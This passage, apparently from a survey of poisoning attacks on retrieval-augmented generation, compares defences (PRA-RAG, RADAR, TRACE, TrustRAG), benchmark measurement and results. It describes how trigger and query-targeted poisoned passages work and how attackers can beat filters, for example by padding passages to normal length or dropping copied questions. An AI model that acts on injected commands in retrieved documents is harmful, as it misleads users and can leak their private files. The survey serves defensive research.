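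2. Represent each subset by joining its three embeddings end to end.
3. Choose the subset that needs the smallest radius around it to take in more than half of all the subsets.
4. Average its three embeddings, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and pass the result to the generator.

Step 4 requires access to the generator's embedding layer. For models available only through an API, Llama 3 8B turns the average back into text.

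The guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be entirely clean. With one poisoned passage among eight, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean. With two, only 20 are, and the guarantee no longer applies. It also fails with two poisoned passages among ten, because only 56 of the 120 subsets are clean. The vote in the earlier example could withstand three poisoned passages.

PRA-RAG's guarantee is also much weaker than RobustRAG's, because it limits how far poisoning can move the averaged embedding but doesn't ensure that the answer stays correct. Under PoisonedRAG, the average limit was about 70° to 80° with Mistral 7B and 100° to 110° with Vicuna 7B. Two embeddings at 90° have a cosine similarity of zero, so these limits would allow the context to change almost completely. To show that the chosen subset is clean, Tan and colleagues must also assume that subsets containing poison lie apart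 from the clean ones, although they say elsewhere that they don't assume strict separation. A subset containing a passage like BadRAG's, which is mostly genuine prose, might well lie close to the clean ones.

The measured results are better than the guarantee. The table shows accuracy and then attack success under PoisonedRAG, with one poisoned passage among eight.

| Generator and dataset | No defence | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
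|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 26% / 46% | 66% / 9% | 62% / 1% |
| Mistral, MS MARCO | 33% / 18% | 66% / 12% | 63% / 1% |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 17% / 48% | 56% / 24% | 37% / 3% |
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | 31% / 45% | 40% / 8% | 49% / 1% |
| Vicuna, MS MARCO | 35% / 33% | 40% / 7% | 68% / 1% |
| Vicuna, HotpotQA | 23% / 43% | 31% / 10% | 49% / 0% |

PRA-RAG had a lower attack success rate than RobustRAG in every comparison, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers with Mistral. With GPT-5 mini, attacks on PRA-RAG succeeded at most 9% of the time. PRA-RAG also kept attack success at 3% or less when four of twenty passages were poisoned, a case its guarantee doesn't cover.

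PRA-RAG answered in about 6 seconds, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG. With sixteen passages, the number of subsets grew to 560 and the time to more than a minute, but sampling 200 subsets cut the time to about 12 seconds.

### RADAR: agreement between answers, and a memory

RADAR, which Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, designed for web search, starts like RobustRAG by answering from each document separately. A smaller model then scores how strongly each pair of answers agrees or conflicts. RADAR labels each document 1 (keep) or 0 (discard) to minimise

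E = Σ [ yᵢ · Fᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · Sᵢ ] + Σ Mᵢⱼ · |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The label of document i is yᵢ. Sᵢ is high for a document that ranks well and agrees with the others, Fᵢ is high for one that contradicts widely supported answers, and Mᵢⱼ measures how much documents i and j agree. The last sum, over all pairs, penalises keeping one document and discarding another that agrees with it. A standard minimum-cut algorithm finds the best labelling exactly.

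Finding the exact minimum doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because if the poisoned documents form the largest group that agrees, the best labelling keeps them and discards the correct ones.

RADAR's other addition is a memory of its previous answer, which it treats as an extra document when someone asks the question again. It updates its belief π in that answer using L, the average support from the new documents:

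new belief = π · L / (π · L + (1 − π) · (1 − L))

If π is 0.8 and L is only 0.3, the new belief is still 0.63. The memory makes a sudden burst of poisoned documents less effective, but it can also slow the system's response to a real change.

The table shows accuracy and then attack success on RealtimeQA with DeepSeek, when prompt injections occupy the top ranks.

| Poisoned documents | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | RADAR |
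|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 69% | 75% |
| 1 of 10 | 25% / 74% | 64% / 7% | 69% / 11% |
| 2 of 10 | 18% / 82% | 48% / 28% | 64% / 30% |
| 3 of 50 | 14% / 86% | 59% / 25% | 61% / 30% |

RADAR gives more correct answers than RobustRAG, but attacks on RADAR succeed slightly more often. The two take about the same time because both generate an answer for every document.

The memory mattered more in a test of 500 questions, most of which had answers that changed over the years. When the top-ranked of 50 documents contained an injection, RADAR's accuracy was 63.6% with the memory and 48.4% without it. RobustRAG reached 61.3% when it also received all the earlier documents.

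The RADAR paper describes a failure on a question about a football competition. The search returned only one informative document, and a poisoned document ranked first determined the answer. The following year, RADAR's memory helped preserve an outdated answer even though a correct document was available. Like voting, the defence needs enough clean documents that answer the question.

Neither PRA-RAG's tests nor RADAR's included a trigger or query-clustering attack. PRA-RAG also states that it focuses on false text rather than prompt injection, which is UniC-RAG's default payload.

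### Who may write to the corpus

These defences all work only if most of the useful passages are clean, so a defender also has reason to limit who can add documents. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest strict controls on access to the corpus, integrity checks on retrieved documents, and provenance records that show whether a document came from a trusted source.

These controls suit a closed collection. A company that indexes only its own manuals can restrict uploads to a few employees and check that nobody has altered a file since its approval. An assistant that searches a person's own files, like the one Phantom targets, is harder to protect. It could leave email attachments and downloads out of its index until the user approves them, but it would miss some files the user wants.

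Provenance is even harder to secure for open sources. It usually relies on cryptographic signatures, and some authority has to issue the signing keys. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that it isn't clear who would do this for RAG systems. Accepting only signed documents would also exclude much of the web and make the system less useful. A valid signature shows only who published a text and that it hasn't changed since, so an integrity check on a copy of Wikipedia would accept a malicious edit made before the page was copied.

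Provenance could still make a vote harder to manipulate. If RobustRAG grouped passages by publisher and gave each publisher one vote, five poisoned pages from one website would count once. An attacker would then need poisoned pages from several publishers that appear independent, which takes more work but is possible on the open web.

Records for agent memory need to include where the text of each entry originally came from. In MemPoison, the agent itself writes the poisoned entry, so a log of who wrote to the memory would list only the agent.

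### Tracing a wrong answer

If an attack succeeds anyway, the operator has to find the documents responsible. RAGForensics (2025) starts from a suspected answer. It retrieves texts in rounds and asks a language model to judge which of them led to the answer, so that the operator can remove them. *Who Taught the Lie?* also assigns responsibility for an answer to the poisoned texts behind it.

The simplest way to test whether a passage caused a false answer is to remove it and ask the question again. This works if only one passage is poisoned. If five passages support the same false answer, removing any one of them may change nothing, so the test can miss all five. Isolation avoids this problem because the system produces a separate answer from each passage. If it saves those answers, the operator can see which passages supported the false one.

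Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, trace individual tokens with a method called TRACE. It runs before the system answers and doesn't need anyone to suspect a problem. For each retrieved document, it measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the generator will begin a confident answer:

influence of token i = ‖ gradient of log Pr(confident opening | document) with respect to token i's embedding ‖

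TRACE collects the most influential tokens, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and looks for phrases that recur across documents. It then repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase in place of the confident opening. If influential tokens also recur in this second pass, it raises an alarm. The recurring phrase is often the attacker's chosen answer.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE against PoisonedRAG, with five poisoned documents and five retrieved documents per question. At its more sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks on three models. RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% and took longer. The low false-alarm rates in the paper come from stricter settings. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions.

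TRACE also has trouble when good documents agree. In a small test of 17 questions, each with at least three clean passages supporting the correct answer, it raised false alarms 39% of the time. An operator who deleted the documents behind each alarm would sometimes delete the best evidence.

TRACE is of limited use against many trigger attacks because even its sensitive setting requires a phrase to recur in three documents. It would miss a lone Phantom document. RAGForensics seems better suited to this case because it checks texts individually, but someone must first notice that the answer is wrong. A user who receives one of BadRAG's slanted but factual summaries may never notice a problem.

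### Documents that nobody has triggered

Tracing can do very little about a dormant document. RAGForensics needs a suspicious answer and TRACE needs a set of retrieved passages, but a dormant document hasn't yet been retrieved or affected an answer. Tracing therefore can't protect the first victim. If the payload sends private files to an outside address, finding the document later won't recover them.

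Tracing is more useful after the first incident. An operator who finds one UniC-RAG passage can search the corpus for its payload and probably remove the other 99 before anyone retrieves them. Searching for the trigger could likewise find AgentPoison's entries. Provenance records could also reveal other documents from the same source, even if their wording differs. For example, a Phantom attacker who planted separate documents for several brands could use different text in each, leaving the source as the only link between them.

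A defender could also look for dormant documents by adding likely triggers, such as the names of companies and public figures, to a varied set of questions. A passage that the retriever returns for almost every question containing a particular name would deserve inspection. This test runs only the retriever, so checking a list of names would take fairly little compute. The test would be much less practical against AgentPoison, whose trigger can be any short sequence of tokens.

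## How the attacks are measured, and what happens when others test them

An attack's success rate depends on what researchers count as success, which differs between papers. When other teams repeated the attacks under a common set of rules, some published rates held up and others fell to zero.

### One experiment, several success rates

Suppose an attacker wants a system to refuse five questions and plants five passages for each. The system retrieves five passages per question, with these results:

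| Question | Poisoned passages retrieved | Refuses under attack | Refuses without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | yes | no |
| 2 | 5 | yes | no |
| 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | no | no |
| 5 | 0 | yes | yes |

The retrieval success rate is 80% if retrieving one poisoned passage counts as success, as in the tests of GASLITE and UniC-RAG, but 40% if every retrieved passage must be poisoned, as in AgentPoison's tests.

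The attack success rate also depends on how it is calculated. The system refuses four of the five questions, which gives 80%. Counting only the questions for which it retrieved at least one poisoned passage gives 75%, and counting only those for which it retrieved nothing but poisoned passages gives 100%. Subtracting the one refusal that would have happened without the attack leaves three of five, or 60%. AgentPoison's rate for the target action is calculated like the 100% figure, because it leaves out every query for which retrieval failed. UniC-RAG's refusal rates and Phantom's rates for GPT-4 are calculated like the 80% figure, with no baseline to subtract.

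Success rates for trigger attacks also cover only questions that contain the trigger. If an attack works on 99% of those questions but only one question in 10,000 contains the trigger, it affects about one question in 10,000. In the MIRAGE paper, Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker can rarely get a trigger into a user's question in open-domain settings. This is a strong objection to AgentPoison, whose triggers are artificial. They also criticise BadRAG, but the objection is weaker there because BadRAG's triggers are words people already use. Yang and colleagues, who tested rerankers, consider attacks on specific questions the most realistic threat and concentrated on those.

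Researchers must also decide which outputs count as successful attacks. Unlike text matching, a language model acting as judge can recognise an answer that repeats a false claim only to reject it, but its verdict depends on the question it is given. *Semantic Chameleon* scored the same 15 attack scenarios in two ways. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60% of the attacks succeeded, but only 6.7% of the outputs violated safety rules. On GPT-5.3, the figures were 46.7% and 33.3%. Claude therefore looks more vulnerable than GPT-5.3 when judged by attack success, but much safer when judged by rule violations. *Semantic Chameleon* attributes this to Claude's tendency to acknowledge the planted text without giving instructions that a user could act on.

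### RAG Security Bench

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks and 7 defences in one setup, RAG Security Bench. Its 15 datasets are five standard ones and two expanded versions of each. By default, Contriever retrieves five passages by cosine similarity, and GPT-4o mini writes the answers. GPT-4o mini also judges whether each answer matches the attacker's target.

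The benchmark includes AgentPoison, BadRAG and Phantom, all aimed at making the system refuse any question that contains the trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 questions for each type of attack, dropping any for which the clean system already gave the attacker's answer. They left out PR-Attack because, they say, attackers can't alter users' questions. Yet they included AgentPoison, whose trigger is an optimised string that somebody would have to insert into the question.

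The table gives the attack success rates. For BadRAG and Phantom, the second figure comes from a further test that used the dot product instead of cosine similarity.

| Dataset | AgentPoison, cosine | BadRAG, cosine / dot product | Phantom, cosine / dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99% | 35% / 81% | 0% / 97% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 30% / 77% | 0% / 97% |
| MS MARCO | 100% | 6% / 72% | 0% / 97% |

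AgentPoison also reached 99% with the dot product on Natural Questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the paper reports the attack's success rate as 0% in one place and 100% in another. The 100% figure is more likely, because the poisoned passages filled the results on that dataset too.

### Why Phantom scored zero

BadRAG and Phantom score low mostly because of retrieval. With cosine similarity, Phantom's passages never reached the top five. Changing only the scoring rule got them retrieved, so the rule explains most of the gap between the benchmark's results and those in the original papers. With the dot product, BadRAG's rates are close to the 72% to 75% that its paper reported for GPT-4.

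Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dot product gives attackers more freedom because it depends on the length of an embedding as well as its direction. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the geometry of Phantom's loss. In the earlier example, adding the trigger moved a question from (2, 0) to (2, 1), and the successful poisoned passage was at (1, 4). If there is also a legitimate passage at (2, 0), the dot product gives the poisoned passage 6 and the legitimate one 4. Cosine similarity gives them 0.65 and 0.89, so the legitimate passage wins. Phantom's attacker aims the poisoned passage at the shift that the trigger causes, so its direction is a poor match for the whole question. A long embedding can make up for this only under the dot product.

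AgentPoison's success is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a well-designed trigger, but they didn't compare that trigger with one made of random words, and any string shared by the query and the poisoned passages might be enough to get those passages retrieved.

The benchmark also comes closest to directly comparing the Phantom and BadRAG losses, because its versions of the two attacks differ mainly in the loss. Phantom's loss did better with the dot product, and BadRAG's did better with cosine similarity. But the benchmark measures success only on the targeted questions, so it doesn't show which loss is better at keeping a passage from being retrieved when the trigger is absent.

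PoisonedRAG also did worse than in its original tests, with the black-box version succeeding on 62% of Natural Questions queries instead of 97%. Zhang and colleagues had replaced the original generator, PaLM 2, which was no longer available, and had used GPT-4o mini to write the false evidence. They tested their explanation by having GPT-4.1 write the evidence instead, while keeping the replacement generator. The success rate rose to 84%, so the choice of model to write the evidence accounts for much of the difference.

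### Refusals with no poisoned passage

Zhang and colleagues screened the questions separately for the trigger attacks because adding a trigger often made the clean system answer "I don't know". The screening seems to have worked in the default setup, where Phantom scored zero. It was much less effective when they changed the retriever or the generator. In every test in this table, almost no poisoned passages reached the top five.

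| Test on Natural Questions | BadRAG "success" | Phantom "success" |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE as the retriever | 35% | 35% |
| Contriever-MS as the retriever | 16% | 15% |
| Conversation, GPT-4o mini | 20% | 20% |
| Conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% | 73% |

In the last two tests, the question came at the end of a five-turn conversation. The 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet measures how often a cautious model declines to answer when its passages don't help, not the effect of the attack. The attack success rates alone would make Claude look by far the easier of the two models to attack. Some of the defence results have the same problem. Phantom's measured success rate rose from 0% to 30% when the questions were reworded, probably because the rewording led to more ordinary refusals.

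### A corpus with many correct passages

The expanded datasets add either 5 or 30 correct passages for each target question. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions. The last row is the version of CorruptRAG that uses a language model to rewrite its text.

| Attack | Original corpus | 5 added | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| BadRAG | 35% | 1% | 1% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
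| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% |

For most questions in the original corpus, only one retrieved passage supported the correct answer, so the poisoned passages had little competition. The three trigger attacks also mostly failed when retrieval used the dot product, each succeeding on at most 4% of questions in either expanded corpus.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a richer corpus is a simple defense. The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because every added passage begins with an exact copy of the target question, the same technique PoisonedRAG uses. A defender who knew the questions in advance could add such passages, but a company with 30 normal reports on a subject would probably get less protection.

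CorruptRAG held up best because its payload includes a reason not to rely on the other passages. With five added passages per question, its success rate even rose as the system retrieved more text.

### Defences and other RAG designs

RAG Security Bench is one of the few studies that test filters such as TrustRAG against trigger attacks. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions.

| Defence | AgentPoison | BadRAG | PoisonedRAG, black-box |
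|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 35% | 62% |
| Rewording the question | 48% | 34% | 62% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 35% | 60% |
| InstructRAG | 4% | 15% | 57% |
| RobustRAG | 49% | 30% | 31% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 1% | 5% |

InstructRAG, which has the generator justify its answer, defends much better against commands to refuse than against false evidence. Rewording the question halves AgentPoison's success rate, which is consistent with the attack's dependence on an exact string.

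TrustRAG has the lowest rates, but under AgentPoison's attack the protected system answered only 67% of questions correctly, compared with 97% for the unprotected system without an attack. TrustRAG often deleted all five passages even when all were genuine. In the largest expanded datasets, it removed more than 90% of the genuine passages in most tests. Much of its protection seems to come from making the model answer from memory.

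AgentPoison's results against RobustRAG support the AgentPoison paper's argument that answering from each passage separately can't help when all the passages are poisoned. The attack still succeeded 66% to 67% of the time on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and at least 98% of the time on SQuAD (a reading-comprehension dataset) and BoolQ.

The benchmark also includes six RAG designs that are more complex. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 48% to 70% of Natural Questions queries in five of them, so extra steps alone don't protect a system. It succeeded on 11% in the sixth, FLARE, which first has the model answer without documents and searches only if the model seems unsure. AgentPoison succeeded 1% of the time on FLARE but 100% on two other designs. FLARE avoids poisoned passages by rarely searching, which works for well-known facts but would offer less protection for a company's internal files, where the model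 usually has to search.

AgentPoison's success against an agent that answers multi-step questions depended heavily on the model. The attack succeeded 83% of the time with GPT-4o, 59% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16% with DeepSeek-V3 and 4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues describe such agents as highly vulnerable, which fits the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

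### Filters that detect how the poison was written

A defence can do well in a test by detecting a quirk of the test's poisoned passages. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, looked for two such quirks: an exact copy of the target question in the passage, and a passage length that is unusual for the corpus.

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. In 8 of them, the poisoned passages verifiably contained the question. Another 5 used poisoned passages with a different giveaway, such as a fragment repeated up to ten times. In one of these 5, the poisoned passages had 119 to 162 words and every clean passage had exactly 100, so a filter that only counted words would have been almost perfect. For 6 evaluations, Kumar and Sahaym couldn't determine how the poisoned passages had been built. 12 of the 21 evaluations don't include the number of clean passages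 the filter discarded at the proposed setting.

To measure how much the copied question matters, Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from PoisonedRAG's published passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions, but RAGuard, a filter that examines the content of each passage, missed 76.3% of them, up from 19.1%.

They also ran TrustRAG's own code on these passages. With the copied question, the first stage removed 99% of the poisoned passages in the top five. But all five retrieved passages were poisoned in 86 of the 100 cases, and TrustRAG left the generator with no passages in 84 cases. A test like this can't show whether a filter separates bad passages from good ones, because there are hardly any good ones to keep.

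Kumar and Sahaym didn't run trigger attacks, but they measured TrojanRAG's published passages. These contain no copied questions, but most are 10 to 36 words long, while the corpus is cut into passages of exactly 100 words. A filter could catch these short passages by length alone, but an attacker could avoid that by adding text.

### Good ranking, bad decisions

A filter usually gives each passage a suspicion score and discards those above a threshold. Researchers often report the AUC, which depends only on whether poisoned passages score higher than clean ones. Suppose two clean passages score 0.01 and 0.05, two poisoned ones score 0.90 and 0.95, and the threshold is 0.5. The AUC is a perfect 1, and the filter catches both poisoned passages. If the attacker rewrites the poisoned passages so that they score 0.20 and 0.30, the AUC is still 1, but the filter misses both.

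Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter that caught every poisoned passage in a test on medical abstracts. They then padded the poisoned passages to a normal length with shuffled, meaningless words. The filter's AUC stayed high at 0.953, but at its fixed threshold it missed 98.6% of the padded passages. The padding also raised the share missed by TrustRAG's first stage from zero to 82.7%.

The trained filter had learned to treat short passages as suspicious. With length removed from its inputs, it missed only 2.6% of the padded passages. Setting the original filter's threshold to discard 5% of the clean passages would have reduced the misses to 32.1%. Removing the copied question and also matching the length lowered the AUC to about 0.5, so no threshold could do better than guessing.

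Kumar and Sahaym recommend that researchers report the share of poisoned passages missed and the share of clean ones discarded, both at the threshold they would actually use. They also recommend counting an attacker's edits only if the system still retrieves the passage and the payload is intact. Their tests were small, with 40 questions per corpus, one retriever and at most about 34,000 documents. In three of the four corpora, the poisoned passages came from templates they had rebuilt, so the test on PoisonedRAG's own passages is the most convincing.

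### When several attackers want different answers

Nearly all published tests have a single attacker, but several attackers may target a valuable question. For example, two companies might both plant documents about which phone is best. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks alone and then against one another. In each competitive round, two to seven attackers targeted the same question, each with a different wrong answer. The table shows the results for four of the attacks.

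| Attack | Alone | In competition |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84.2% | 12.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73.8% | 7.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues' method | 41.4% | 6.2% |

Some of the decline is unavoidable, since two equally strong attackers who want different answers can't normally both win. But some attacks lose much more than others. GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG look about equally effective alone, while in competition GASLITE wins nearly five times as often.

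Chen and colleagues summarise each attack's strength as a number θ, using a model originally designed for ranking by paired comparisons:

probability that attack i beats attack j = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

GASLITE has a θ of 1.69 and white-box PoisonedRAG has 0.11, so the model predicts that GASLITE beats it about 83% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute GASLITE's strength mainly to retrieval, because its passages push rivals' out of the top results. But their retrieval figures for GASLITE are hard to reconcile. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the top-k results that are poisoned with the share of planted passages that appear there, is about 0.2 in a test with four attackers but almost 1 in the randomised rounds.

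The defences were also tested against GASLITE. With only one attacker, TrustRAG reduced black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 73.8% to 5.2%, but GASLITE's only from 87.2% to 80.4%. TrustRAG therefore seems much weaker against GASLITE than tests with PoisonedRAG would suggest. RobustRAG did little against either attack, with GASLITE still succeeding 75.0% of the time and black-box PoisonedRAG 75.8%. In these tests, GASLITE's attacker knew the target questions and used a persuasive payload, so the task differed from covering a whole subject.

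The competition included no trigger attacks. An attacker using Phantom would probably face rivals, since a famous brand is an obvious trigger for both its critics and its advertisers. An attacker using AgentPoison might avoid rivals by using a string that nobody else has chosen.

### Errors that nobody planted

Attack papers usually start with a clean corpus, but real collections already contain mistakes. Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how models handle such mistakes without any attacker in *RAGSTRESS*. They wrote a short reference article for each of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, then had a language model create 12 damaged versions of each article. They tested five models on 700 of the questions. The table shows accuracy for three of these models. Figures for false facts are averages over three levels of severity.

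| Retrieved passages | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.7% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mixed, about 79% damaged | 95.0% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| False facts only | 74.7% | 29.9% | 27.2% |

The three models perform almost equally well when given clean passages. When the passages are false, Claude Opus 4.6 answers more than twice as many questions correctly as Qwen3-32B, even though Qwen is slightly more accurate without any passages. A model's accuracy without passages is therefore a poor predictor of how well it resists false ones.

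Every model looks safer on the mixed corpus than when all the retrieved evidence is false. This difference matters for AgentPoison, which tries to fill the results with poisoned entries, whereas a single Phantom document would appear beside clean ones. The comparison is indirect, because the false evidence contained plain errors, with no triggers or injected commands. The models had probably also seen many of the exam questions in training.

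### Tests on models from 2026

The newest generators are still vulnerable to poisoned documents, although most of the evidence comes from small tests without triggers. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes five cases of retrieval and corpus poisoning in a larger set of attacks on agents. Four of the five succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.5, three against Gemini 3 Flash, and two each against Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Across the nine agents tested, 26 of 45 attempts succeeded, and no agent resisted all five attacks. Five cases per agent are too few to compare the models reliably.

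MemPoison's high success rates on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a separate memory system storing the poison, are better evidence on triggers.

Researchers have updated their generators faster than their retrievers. *Architecture Matters* (2026), for example, compares several RAG designs using GPT-5 mini, but retrieves with Contriever and the dot product, a combination that is unusually easy to attack. There is less evidence on retrievers available only through an API. Besides AgentPoison's test on an OpenAI embedding model, there is one by Ben-Tov and Sharif, which measured retrieval but not the generator's output.

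### Experiments and real incidents

All the trigger and query-clustering results described so far come from experiments, not real attacks. Some experiments used real software, such as ChatRTX and OpenWebUI, but the researchers ran their own copies and planted the documents themselves.

There are ethical reasons for testing these attacks privately. Planting false medical advice on the open web, for example, could harm people who believe it. The paper on *ToxicRAG* (2026), an attack that uses a single poisoned document, states that no poisoned text went to a public search engine, a commercial system or anyone else's account. But private tests can't show how often a public site's moderators would delete a poisoned page, whether a search company would index it, or how many users would ask a question that activates the attack.

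A real trigger attack might also be hard to recognise. A system that refuses questions about one company looks much like a cautious model, as the refusals in RAG Security Bench show. A user who sees a single refusal has little reason to report it. An operator would have to compare refusal rates for questions with and without particular names, and check which documents the system retrieved each time, to notice the pattern.
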